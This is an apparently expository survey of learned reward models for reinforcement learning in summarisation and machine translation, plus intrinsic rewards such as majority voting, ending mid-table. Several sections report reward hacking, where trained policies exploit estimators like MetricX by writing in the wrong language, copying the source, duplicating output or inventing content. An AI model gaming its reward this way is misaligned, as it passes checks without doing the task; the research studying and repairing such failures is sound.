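*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) replaced ROUGE with human ratings taken from *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018). The data covered 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles, each with four summaries from neural systems and one consisting of the published highlights. Crowd workers scored the overall quality of all 2,500 summaries on a three-point scale, which ran from −1 to 1 in the data that Böhm and colleagues used. They report five raters per summary, although Chaganty and colleagues mention only two or three.

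Böhm and colleagues first used the ratings to test existing metrics. Besides correlation, they measured how well each metric found the good summaries. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the top two of the five for its article. Precision is the share of a metric's picks that were good, and recall is the share of the good summaries that the metric picked.

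| Score | Needs a reference | Spearman correlation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.274 | 0.390 | 0.426 |
| ROUGE-2 | Yes | 0.259 | 0.408 | 0.444 |
| BLEU-4 | Yes | 0.311 | 0.409 | 0.446 |
| METEOR | Yes | 0.305 | 0.409 | 0.444 |
| Similarity of BERT vectors | Yes | 0.312 | 0.440 | 0.484 |
| Learned reward, regression loss | No | 0.487 | 0.544 | 0.597 |
| Learned reward, preference loss | No | 0.505 | 0.556 | 0.608 |

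Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L picked were good, which is no better than random picking could do. Barring ties, at most two of an article's five summaries can count as good, so a random pick would be good up to 40% of the time.

### Two losses and a frozen BERT

The learned reward $R(x,y)$ takes an article $x$ and a summary $y$. Böhm and colleagues tried two ways of fitting it to the average human rating $R^*(x,y)$. The regression loss is the mean squared error over all $|X|$ articles and their $N$ summaries:

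$$L_{\text{reg}}=\frac{1}{|X|\,N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[R^*(x,y_i)-R(x,y_i)\big]^2$$

The preference loss uses only the order of the ratings. It turns the rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$ of two summaries of the same article into a probability that the first is better:

$$P(y_i\succ y_j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

Training then raises this probability for the summary that people rated higher:

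$$L_{\text{pref}}=-\frac{1}{|X|\,N(N-1)/2}\sum_{x}\;\sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)}\log P(y^+\succ y^-)$$

The inner sum runs over pairs in which raters scored $y^+$ above $y^-$, so ties add nothing. Five summaries per article make ten pairs. If the better summary has a reward of 2 and the worse one a reward of 1, the probability is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the sum. If the rewards are swapped, the pair adds 1.31. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the sum, which suits algorithms such as GRPO that compare outputs for the same input.

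The best version of the reward used BERT to turn the article and the summary into separate 1,024-number vectors, averaging over overlapping windows when a text exceeded BERT's limit of 512 tokens. A small network with one hidden layer took both vectors and returned the reward. Böhm and colleagues trained only this small network and left BERT as it was, partly because they had so little data, with about 1,600 training summaries in each round of cross-validation.

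BERT mattered much more than the choice of loss. When a smaller text encoder replaced BERT and the preference loss was kept, the correlation was 0.318, about the same as BLEU's. The supplement to *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* shows no significant difference between the two losses when both used BERT ($p=0.47$). A few thousand ratings were apparently enough only because BERT had already learned from a large amount of human text.

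The learned reward's Pearson correlation with human ratings reached 0.531, and noise in the ratings does not explain why it was no higher. Chaganty and colleagues found that, for overall quality, different people's ratings of the same summary varied as much as true quality varied between summaries. Even with that much noise, a perfect reward would have a correlation of about 0.91 with the average of five ratings, or 0.87 with the average of three.

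The ratings were also limited because the crowd workers judged each summary's language without seeing the article. Chaganty and colleagues left the choice of content to future work. The reward network received the article as well as the summary, but its labels held almost no information about whether the summary was true to the article or covered the main points, and more raters would not have changed that.

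### Training summarisers on the learned reward

Böhm and colleagues trained two summarisers on the learned reward. NeuralTD selects sentences from the article and trains a new policy for each article, as in the work on ROUGE. ExtAbsRL selects sentences and then rewrites them. Its reward for each new sentence is the difference between the learned scores with and without that sentence. They compared NeuralTD with two systems trained on ROUGE: Refresh and a version of ExtAbsRL that skips the rewriting. Five people rated summaries of 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. To evaluate ExtAbsRL with rewriting, three people rated summaries of 20 articles.

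| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Selecting sentences (30 articles, 5 raters)* | | | | |
| NeuralTD | Learned | 39.6 | 36.5 | 2.52 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 36.6 | 2.27 |
| ExtAbsRL without rewriting | ROUGE | 41.5 | 37.8 | 1.66 |
| *Selecting and rewriting (20 articles, 3 raters)* | | | | |
| ExtAbsRL | Learned | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 |
| ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 |

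ROUGE scores fell as human ratings rose, and ROUGE ranked the three sentence-selecting systems in the opposite order to the raters. Both of the learned reward's wins were statistically significant ($p=0.009$ against Refresh and $p=0.006$ in the rewriting test), although 20 or 30 news articles are a narrow basis for a general claim.

The rewriting test is the better evidence about the reward, because it compared two versions of the same system. They differed mainly in the reward, but the version with the learned reward also had to stop adding sentences once its summary reached 1.2 times the length of the reference, which was roughly the length of the original version's summaries. It got the higher rating on 15 of the 20 articles and the lower one on 3. Two of its summaries had redundant sentences, compared with six of the original version's. This fits the ratings behind the reward, since the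 crowd workers had judged redundancy too. Factual errors remained. In one article, the boxer Mayweather was late for a workout and his opponent Pacquiao promised to be on time, but a summary had Mayweather making the promise. Training with the reward could do little to prevent such errors, because it affected only the part of the system that selects sentences.

NeuralTD also received a hand-tuned bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that it selected. Böhm and colleagues chose 0.5 after reading summaries produced with values from 0.1 to 0.9. The supplement's plots show learned scores running from roughly 3.5 to 5, so if training used that scale, selecting all three sentences would have added 1.5, about the full range of the learned scores. Like the Summary Loop, NeuralTD relied on the usual layout of news articles, and the bonus added a judgement about content that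 the ratings lacked. No version of NeuralTD was trained on the bonus alone, so it is unclear how much of the 2.52 came from the learned reward.

ExtAbsRL still depended on reference summaries when trained with the learned reward. Its stopping rule used their length, though a fixed limit could probably have replaced it, and its rewriting component had learned from them. Böhm and colleagues contrast their 2,500 rated summaries with the 287,000 reference summaries that supervised systems need, but this reduction applies to NeuralTD and not to ExtAbsRL.

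### A good metric and a good reward

Böhm and colleagues wanted to learn a good reward and did not expect it to be a good metric too. A metric has to rank summaries at every level of quality and should work across genres and kinds of summary. A reward can be specific to one task, and in their view it mainly has to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones. They therefore reported precision and recall for good summaries alongside the correlations.

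The distinction is reasonable, but a reward also has to give low scores to bad text, since a policy in training may produce text far worse than anything the raters saw. According to the supplement to *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, the learned reward gave scores from all over the range to the summaries that people rated lowest, because the training data contained few bad examples. This did little harm in NeuralTD, which could only choose among sentences that journalists had written, but a policy that generates its own text can make many more kinds of mistakes.

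### Comparisons of Reddit summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained such policies at OpenAI, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They collected 64,832 comparisons in which a person chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The raters wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the post and choosing, so unlike the crowd workers in the earlier data, they could notice that a summary was wrong. Two raters still agreed on only about 72% of pairs.

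The researchers chose Reddit mainly because simple methods that copy sentences from the article already do very well on CNN/Daily Mail. Their raters gave the published highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the article's first three sentences 6.23. The researchers examined 20 cases in which a rater strongly favoured the opening sentences. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information not in the article. News sites often write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline. ROUGE uses these highlights as the reference, which may partly explain why it performs poorly on this dataset. The raters' preference for opening sentences also suggests that the bonus in NeuralTD could have raised its ratings considerably.

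The policy was first trained to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. The reward model started as a copy of a policy trained this way, with a new output layer that returns a single number, and its loss was essentially the preference loss of Böhm and colleagues. The policy was then trained with PPO to maximize the reward model's score minus a KL penalty, with $\beta$ set to 0.05. The reward model could score a summary without a reference, but both it and the policy had already learned from references.

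Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation policy ten times larger. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the figure was about 70%, or about 65% after correcting for length. The policies trained with the learned reward wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the larger policy's lead over imitation. As in the earlier experiments, ROUGE scores were slightly higher for the imitation policies.

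Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often different scores agreed with a rater about which of two summaries from the same policy was better. Such agreement is close to what reinforcement learning requires of a reward.

| Policy that wrote the summaries | Another rater | Reward model (6.7B) | ROUGE | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, imitation, 1.3B | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
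| Reddit, imitation, 6.7B | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Reddit, trained on feedback, 6.7B | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| News, imitation, 6.7B | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

The reward model agreed with a rater about as often as a second rater did, even on news, which it had never trained on. But on news, choosing the longer summary did almost as well. ROUGE did no better than chance at comparing summaries from the policy trained on human feedback. Those pairs were harder to judge, and raters agreed with each other on only about 60% of them.

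To compare ROUGE with the reward models as targets for optimisation, the researchers used *best-of-N* selection, which draws $N$ summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation policy and keeps the one with the highest score. They tried values of $N$ up to 2048 and had raters compare the selected summaries with the references. Selecting by ROUGE made quality peak at a smaller $N$ and at a much lower level than selecting by any of three reward models, even though ROUGE was calculated from the post's reference and the reward models did not use it. The test involved selection, not training, but the researchers found that best-of-N and PPO gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward.

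The reward model had learned some things that word counts miss. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model gave the original the higher score 97% of the time. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it longer, the reward model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, and human judges preferred it equally often. When the improved version was shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time, while the judges preferred it 76% of the time. Optimising a policy heavily against an earlier reward model eventually made the policy's summaries worse.

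Stiennon and colleagues' project took thousands of hours of raters' time, and training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days. They could not also have people spend as long writing better references for an imitation policy. Their results therefore show that comparisons improved on the references they had, but not whether comparisons are the best use of a fixed budget.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

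The basic design has changed little since then. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which developers replace the word-predicting layer of a pretrained language model with one that returns a single number. Sizes range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The usual loss is still the preference loss, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) traces to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. During training, each pair has a weight of $1-P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the preferred response being the better one. The weight is 0.05 for a pair that the model orders correctly by 3 points and 0.95 for a pair that it orders wrongly by 3 points. A mislabelled pair can therefore have a large effect on the model, which is one reason to check the labels.

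Methods of collecting preference labels have changed more than the loss function used to train on them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and trained reward models on 26 million of them. People labelled a small "gold" set with help from search engines and other AI models. Language models then labelled a larger "silver" set, given similar gold examples as context. The researchers trained the reward model on the silver labels and used the gold ones to find its mistakes and choose which pairs to label next. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, software filtered and relabelled the remaining millions without further human labelling. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for an earlier open model with 70 billion parameters. The process needs fewer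 human judgements per training pair but still relies on them to guide the automated labelling.

A preference label also doesn't record why someone preferred a response. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a model trained only on such labels tends to learn surface features that happen to correlate with being preferred. Many developers therefore use *generative reward models*, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. The one in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) lists criteria for the case at hand, picks the better of two responses on each criterion or calls a tie, and then names an overall winner.

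The human part of the training data for these models varies widely:

- *EnGRICH* (2026) uses 12,000 comparisons with critiques that people wrote, plus 48,000 with only a preference.
- *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains its reward model by reinforcement learning to reproduce two human judgements, namely which response is better and whether each one leaks private information. The reward model then compares every pair of rollouts in a group, which makes 28 comparisons for eight rollouts.
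- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) takes its labels from several leading AI models, using the median of their scores on each criterion. No person rates the responses.

Reward models can also learn from human preferences indirectly. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, started with 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on these pairs, used it to label more pairs, and trained smaller judges on those labels. They then used the smaller judges to train policies to write stories, and the large judge to rate the results. Smaller judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the large judge more often on human-written stories than those that answered at once, but in seven of eight matched settings their policies reached a lower peak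 rating. These ratings also depend indirectly on Reddit votes, because the large judge was trained on them.

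## Translation quality estimators as rewards

Translation researchers already had plenty of human ratings when they began looking for learned rewards. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) publishes ratings of the systems that compete there, and developers had trained models on those ratings to evaluate translations. Some of these models do *quality estimation*, which predicts a translation's quality from only the source sentence and the translation. Using such a model as the reward makes it possible to train on monolingual text, meaning source sentences without translations.

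### How an estimator learns from ratings

Most WMT ratings are of two kinds, as *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan et al., 2025) explains. In a *direct assessment*, a rater, usually not an expert, scores a translation from 0 to 100. WMT has such scores for nearly 50 language pairs. For *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), professional translators mark each error. A minor error generally adds 1 point and a major one 5, so a perfect translation scores 0, and one with a major error and two minor ones scores 7. MQM ratings are more reliable but expensive, so they exist for only a few language pairs.

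*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) introduced COMET-Kiwi, which joins the translation and the source into one sequence and feeds it to a pretrained multilingual network. A small added network, trained with a regression loss, turns that network's output into a score. The model learned first from 657,000 rated translations in 24 language pairs, with reference translations as an extra input, and then with only sources and translations as input. Its Spearman correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.87 for Romanian–English to 0.38 for English–Japanese. A larger version in *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) raised the correlation by up to 0.10.

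Google's MetricX-24 works in a similar way. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) started from a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters and trained it on direct assessments, then mainly on MQM ratings. The MQM ratings covered only four language pairs, all between English and German, Russian or Chinese. For any other pair, the estimator depends on non-expert ratings and on what the original model had learned about the languages.

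One MetricX-24 model can score a translation with or without a reference, and leaving out the reference lowers its accuracy only slightly. For English–German in WMT's 2024 data, its pairwise agreement with MQM raters, counting ties, was 52.6% without references and 53.2% with them. For English–Spanish, it was 68.5% either way.

Rated data contain few very bad translations, so MetricX-24 adds synthetic ones: empty outputs, random words, fluent sentences unrelated to the source, translations with the end cut off, and translations without final punctuation. None of these synthetic examples is a translation into the wrong language or a copy of the source. The model's input also doesn't specify the requested language.

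### High scores for bad translations

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, found this kind of weakness in earlier estimators from the COMET family. They had their policy write eight translations of each sentence, then fine-tuned it on the one the estimator scored highest. For a Chinese heading, the estimator scored the correct English translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", at 2.84. It scored a version that added five invented rules at 5.60, and a translation into German at 4.58.

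In the worst case, a translation model for Ukrainian, Czech and English fell from 59.4 to 41.4 on BLEURT, a reference-based metric fitted to human ratings, while the estimator's reward rose. COMET, another such metric, rose from 71.2 to 73.6 even though many outputs were in the wrong language. COMET and the estimator were both trained on WMT ratings, which may be why both scored these outputs too highly. He et al. then rejected every candidate that was in the wrong language or was unusually long or short for its source, and BLEURT rose to 65.9. But this rule cannot catch an invented detail in a sentence of normal length.

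Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found that the newer estimators have the same weaknesses. Their method, WALAR, trains a language model to translate between many languages with GRPO and monolingual text. They used MetricX-24 with the sign reversed, so that 0 is the best score and −25 the worst. These are some of the outputs that it scored well:

| Requested translation | Output | MetricX score |
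|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | The source reworded in English | −0.66 |
| English to Chinese | A translation into Japanese | −3.59 |
| English to Chinese | Chinese text with an invented claim that a firm used doorbells to attract customers | −3.70 |
| English to Spanish | A translation into Portuguese | −1.85 |
| English to Spanish | Spanish text with an added sentence about antibiotics | −3.11 |
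| French to German | A translation into Italian | −0.35 |
| French to German | The source reworded in French | −0.37 |

Liu and colleagues do not give MetricX scores for correct translations of these sentences, so the examples don't show that bad outputs score higher than good ones. But every score in the table is better than −5, the penalty for a single major error, although Japanese is useless to a reader who needs Chinese. An unchanged copy of the source gets a perfect score. This makes sense if the estimator mainly measures similarity in meaning, since no translation can be closer in meaning to a sentence than the sentence itself. xCOMET, an estimator from another team, made similar mistakes, such as giving a Korean translation 97.90 out of 100 when the target language was Chinese.

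Training made these errors far more common. LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model for about 100 languages, wrote in the wrong language 7.67% of the time before training and 92.43% after training with MetricX as the only reward. A model with half a billion parameters learned to write every translation twice. MetricX-24 accepts a source, a translation and a reference in one input, so it probably treated the second copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly.

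### Repairing the reward

WALAR adds two checks to the MetricX score. The first is for missing or extra content. A multilingual model turns each word of the source and the output into a vector, and a program pairs up words whose vectors are similar enough in both directions. If the source has $m$ words, the output has $n$ and the program finds $A$ pairs, precision is $A/n$ and recall is $A/m$. Their F1 score simplifies to

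$$F_1=\frac{2A}{m+n}$$

Extra words increase $n$ and omissions reduce $A$, so both lower the score.

The other check uses language-identification software. Word alignment alone would encourage the policy to leave source words untranslated, because a copied word aligns perfectly with itself. A program therefore masks any words in another language before computing the alignment, which gives a filtered output $y'$. The full reward is

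$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the output is in the wrong language}\\ \text{MetricX}(x,y)+20\,F_1(x,y') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

One of the Spanish examples shows the effect. The 16-word English source says that Dr Tony Moll discovered a drug-resistant form of tuberculosis in a region of South Africa. The Spanish output with the added sentence has 47 words, while a plain translation needs about 19. Suppose the program finds 14 pairs in each, and MetricX gives the plain translation the same −3.11 as the padded one.

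| Output | MetricX alone | $F_1$ | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Spanish translation | −3.11 | 28/35 = 0.80 | −3.11 + 16.00 = 12.89 |
| Spanish with added content | −3.11 | 28/63 = 0.44 | −3.11 + 8.89 = 5.78 |
| Portuguese translation | −1.85 | not used | −25 |

MetricX alone ranks the Portuguese version first and can't separate the other two. The repaired reward puts all three in the right order.

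The repair has drawbacks. An increase of 0.1 in F1 is worth 2 points, as much as avoiding two minor errors, so the reward favours word-for-word translation. Good translations of idioms would lose points, as would translations into languages that combine several English words into one. The reward of −25 for using the wrong language also affects how GRPO treats the other rollouts. Suppose seven of eight rollouts score about 10 to 13 and the last is in the wrong language. The group's standard deviation is then about 12, so the three-point gap between the best and worst of the seven becomes a gap of only 0.25 in their advantages. Until the policy reliably writes in the right language, it learns little about which translations are better.

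### Results of WALAR

Liu and colleagues trained on 254,000 monolingual sentences and tested 1,414 language directions on FLORES-101, a set of sentences with human translations in 101 languages. The main measures were spBLEU (BLEU computed on word pieces), xCOMET, MetricX, and a rating from 0 to 100 by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Outputs in the wrong language got the lowest possible score on all of these except spBLEU.

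| Measure | LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca | Fine-tuned on its best outputs | Trained with WALAR | NLLB-200 (1.3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU | 17.27 | 18.82 | 19.49 | 24.32 |
| xCOMET | 64.97 | 67.27 | 71.34 | 71.24 |
| MetricX | −7.42 | −6.70 | −5.40 | −4.84 |
| Gemini rating | 57.25 | | 67.03 | |

For the version fine-tuned on its best outputs, the model generated 32 translations of each sentence and was trained on the one with the highest WALAR reward. This gave about 70% of the improvement in spBLEU but only 36% of the improvement in xCOMET. NLLB-200, an older and much smaller model built only for translation, still scored clearly higher on spBLEU. WALAR also raised spBLEU for two other language models, though by less: from 13.75 to 14.25 for Qwen3-8B and from 16.01 to 16.97 for Translategemma-4B.

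All four measures compare the output with a human translation, so testing still requires references even though training did not. The MetricX result is the weakest evidence because the same model supplied the training reward, although it was also given the reference during testing. Such reuse can inflate scores, a problem researchers call metric interference. xCOMET is not fully independent either, since it shares MetricX's known weaknesses.

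The Gemini rating is more informative. Part of its ten-point rise came from a drop in the share of outputs in the wrong language, from 7.67% to 4.44%. If wrong-language outputs scored 0, the drop would account for about two points. The rest presumably reflects better translations, at least by Gemini's ratings.

Liu and colleagues also trained LLaMAX3 with parts of the reward removed to see what each part contributed. The spBLEU and xCOMET columns give scores for translating out of and into a group of representative languages.

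| Reward | spBLEU (out of / into) | xCOMET (out of / into) | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.73 / 18.81 | 65.73 / 69.46 | 7.67% | 83.0 |
| MetricX | 1.47 / 3.27 | 0.01 / 0.13 | 92.43% | 40.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 / 13.71 | 70.84 / 72.95 | 3.96% | 79.1 |
| Full WALAR reward | 18.11 / 20.87 | 70.25 / 72.43 | 4.44% | 65.2 |
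| Human translations | | | 0% | 62.0 |

The language check prevented the collapse. Adding word alignment then brought the length close to that of human translations and raised spBLEU by about six or seven points. The paper's text describes the full reward as best on both metrics, but xCOMET was slightly higher without word alignment. xCOMET may not have penalised the padding, just as MetricX didn't. Another possible reason is that spBLEU, like word alignment, favours literal translations. The human evaluation didn't include the version without word alignment, so it can't resolve this disagreement between the metrics.

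Liu and colleagues also used references to design the reward. They tried six weights for word alignment and chose 20 because it gave the highest spBLEU on a validation set with human translations. A weight of 5 gave better xCOMET and MetricX scores, so without references they might well have chosen a different weight. They also used spBLEU to select language directions that were neither too easy nor too hard for the model, but training without this filter lowered spBLEU by less than 0.4.

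In the human evaluation, native speakers compared translations from LLaMAX3 before and after WALAR training, without knowing which was which. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's output in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%, and called 34% ties. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51%, 10% and 39%. This is good evidence that training improved the model in those two directions, but it does not show how much each of the three parts of the reward contributed.

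### Updating the reward model during training

WALAR's checks cover only the failures its developers had noticed. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead retrain the reward model as the policy changes. They worked on colloquial subtitles for Chinese videos, which had no human translations. They trained the reward model on unrated pairs of translations, treating GPT-4o's as strong and those by the 7-billion-parameter model they wanted to improve as weak.

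The reward model learned to pick GPT-4o's translation over the original policy's 99.5% of the time, but it worked poorly as a training reward. The policy's reward kept rising while its translations began to include content that was not in the source. GPT-4o's ratings of the policy's translations first moved closer to its ratings of its own, then dropped back. The two sets of translations were easy to tell apart, so high accuracy on them is little evidence that the reward model can judge the new kinds of output that appear during training.

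RIVAL therefore alternates between two steps. With the policy $\pi$ fixed, the reward model $r$ learns to separate strong translations from the policy's latest ones, along with some from earlier rounds. With the reward model fixed, GRPO trains the policy to raise its reward. Both steps act on the same quantity, in opposite directions:

$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\pi})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{strong}})\big]$$

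If the policy has learned to invent content, the new weak examples contain inventions and the reward model can learn to mark them down.

| Model, Chinese–English subtitles | GPT-4o rating (1 to 4) | COMET-Kiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Imitation of GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, first round | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.53 | 66.49 |

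The second round beat imitation, but in the third the GPT-4o rating fell while COMET-Kiwi rose slightly. The GPT-4o ratings are also partly circular, because GPT-4o both wrote the strong translations and rated the policy's. It gave its own translations 4.00. However, Li and colleagues found that its ratings agreed closely with those of three human raters.

On WMT news translation, the reward model was given a second output that predicts BLEU. Without it, BLEU for English–Chinese fell from 33.3 to 30.1 over three rounds, although COMET-Kiwi rose from 69.6 to 71.9. With it, BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 and COMET-Kiwi from 69.1 to 72.6. Simple imitation of the reference translations had already reached 38.8 BLEU and 71.4 COMET-Kiwi. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), training on COMET-family scores alone similarly led to vague paraphrases and copied source words, so BLEU was included directly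 in the reward.

Both solutions bring references back into training. RIVAL's reward model needs a strong translation of every sentence it is trained on, although the policy does not. The method may also stop improving the policy once it translates as well as GPT-4o, which supplies the strong translations. The reward model is still trained to prefer GPT-4o's translation in every pair, even when the policy's is better, so it may learn to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of good translation.

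### Combining two estimators

Another way to cover an estimator's weaknesses is to average it with a different kind of score. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, combined COMET-Kiwi with LaBSE, a model that turns sentences into vectors so that sentences with the same meaning lie close together, whatever their language. Their reward is

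$$r(x,y)=\tfrac12\big(r_{\text{LaBSE}}(x,y)+r_{\text{COMET-Kiwi}}(x,y)\big)$$

where $r_{\text{LaBSE}}$ is the cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors. LaBSE should lower the reward for a fluent translation that means something else. It offers no protection against copying, since a sentence has a similarity of 1 with itself. LaBSE also learned from parallel text.

Before training, they tested the scores on 13 languages. For each of 50 sentences, they ranked six candidates: the human translation, four increasingly damaged versions, and a nonsense sentence. They then correlated each score with the rank. Rank 1 was the best, so a perfect score would have a correlation of −1.

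| Target language | LaBSE | COMET-Kiwi | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | −0.890 | −0.119 | −0.872 |
| Yoruba | −0.942 | −0.813 | −0.929 |
| Arabic | −0.923 | −0.937 | −0.964 |
| Traditional Chinese | −0.892 | −0.866 | −0.885 |

COMET-Kiwi barely distinguished correct Tibetan translations from nonsense. It was also weaker on Yoruba than on most other languages. For both languages, combining it with LaBSE worked slightly worse than using LaBSE alone.

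Garcia-Estrada and colleagues then trained two sizes of NLLB-200 with GRPO on English sentences. All 13 languages improved at both sizes on chrF++, which counts the character and word sequences that an output shares with a reference. But the size of the gains did not follow the correlations measured before training. Arabic had the best correlation and gained only 0.08 points with the smaller model and 0.68 with the larger, while Traditional Chinese, with one of the weaker correlations, gained 3.94 and 5.03. A reward that separates good translations from damaged ones may still fail to rank several decent translations of the same sentence.

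The smaller model gained 3.01 points on Tibetan at its best checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. In a longer run, its Tibetan score fell from 23.4 to below 2. The rewards within each group had become almost equal, and GRPO magnified the tiny differences that remained. Early stopping avoids this collapse but requires a development set, and scoring that set with chrF++ requires more human translations.

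The paper also concludes that the method helps most where the original model is weakest, and so where parallel text is scarcest, but its figures do not support this. Traditional Chinese had the lowest starting score and the largest gain, but it is a special case because NLLB-200 often confuses it with Simplified Chinese. Among the other 12 languages, starting score and gain had a positive correlation of 0.67, so languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more. Swahili started highest and gained 2.30 points with the larger model, while Yoruba started near the bottom and gained 0.12.

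A small human test covered four languages, with one annotator comparing about 50 pairs of translations in each. For Traditional Chinese, the annotator preferred the trained model's translation 68% of the time and the original model's 8%. Preferences in the other three languages were not significant. In Bengali, where chrF++ had risen by almost 2 points, the annotator preferred the original model's translation 31% of the time and the trained model's 20%.

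## Rewards from the model's own agreement and confidence

An *intrinsic reward* is computed from the policy's own behaviour, so unlike estimators such as MetricX, it needs no ratings or answers for the task. It favours answers that the policy gives often, or wording that has a high probability under the policy. Most studies of these rewards use mathematics problems because a program can check whether two final answers match, and researchers can later use stored answers to measure whether the model improved.

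### Majority voting

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on benchmark questions without using the stored answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, a program samples $N$ rollouts, extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each, and treats the most common answer $\hat a$ as correct. Such an answer is a *pseudo-label*. Each rollout then gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the vote and 0 if it does not:

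$$r_i=\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a],\qquad \hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j=a]$$

In the main experiments, Zuo and colleagues took a vote over 64 rollouts and trained on 32 of them with GRPO. They trained a separate copy of the model for each benchmark, using AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 for mathematics and GPQA for science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
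| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | 12.9 | 35.6 | 46.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after | 40.2 | 68.1 | 83.4 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 4.6 | 23.3 | 48.6 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 10.0 | 32.3 | 63.7 | 34.1 |

The Qwen model's average rose by 76%, although its GPQA score fell slightly. The model was trained on the test questions themselves, but training on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others. On MATH-500, training on answers chosen by voting worked almost as well as training on the same questions with their true answers.

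Some of the gain probably came from finishing answers properly. Before training, a smaller Qwen model scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels and 36.3% on the middle level, which is odd if mathematical ability was the obstacle. Its answers to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072. After training, its answers to those questions averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct.

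Voting also worked on AIME, even though only 37% of the first pseudo-labels were right. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers varied so much that most differed from the pseudo-label and correctly received zero, so 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

Even when most rewards are correct, they can still train the model toward a wrong answer. Suppose ten rollouts contain one right answer, three copies of the same wrong answer, and six other wrong answers. Majority voting rewards the repeated wrong answer. Six of the ten rewards are correct, but GRPO gives the three copies an advantage of +1.53 and the right answer −0.65, the same as the six other wrong answers.

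Still, training did more than make the models repeat their most common answers, because the trained models did better than a vote among the original model's answers. In the study of unsupervised rewards by He and colleagues, the most common of 1,024 answers from the original 7-billion-parameter model was right 50.8% of the time, while single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. (Their appendix gives the benchmark as AIME 2024, but 68.1% is the AMC score that Zuo and colleagues reported.)

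### Confidence as a reward

Other intrinsic rewards use the policy's probabilities directly and need only one rollout. Let $p_t$ be the policy's distribution over the next token at position $t$, $y_t$ the token it generated, $T$ the length of the output, and $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac1T\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)$ | Distributions far from uniform |
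| Negative token entropy | $\frac1T\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ | Probability concentrated on few tokens |
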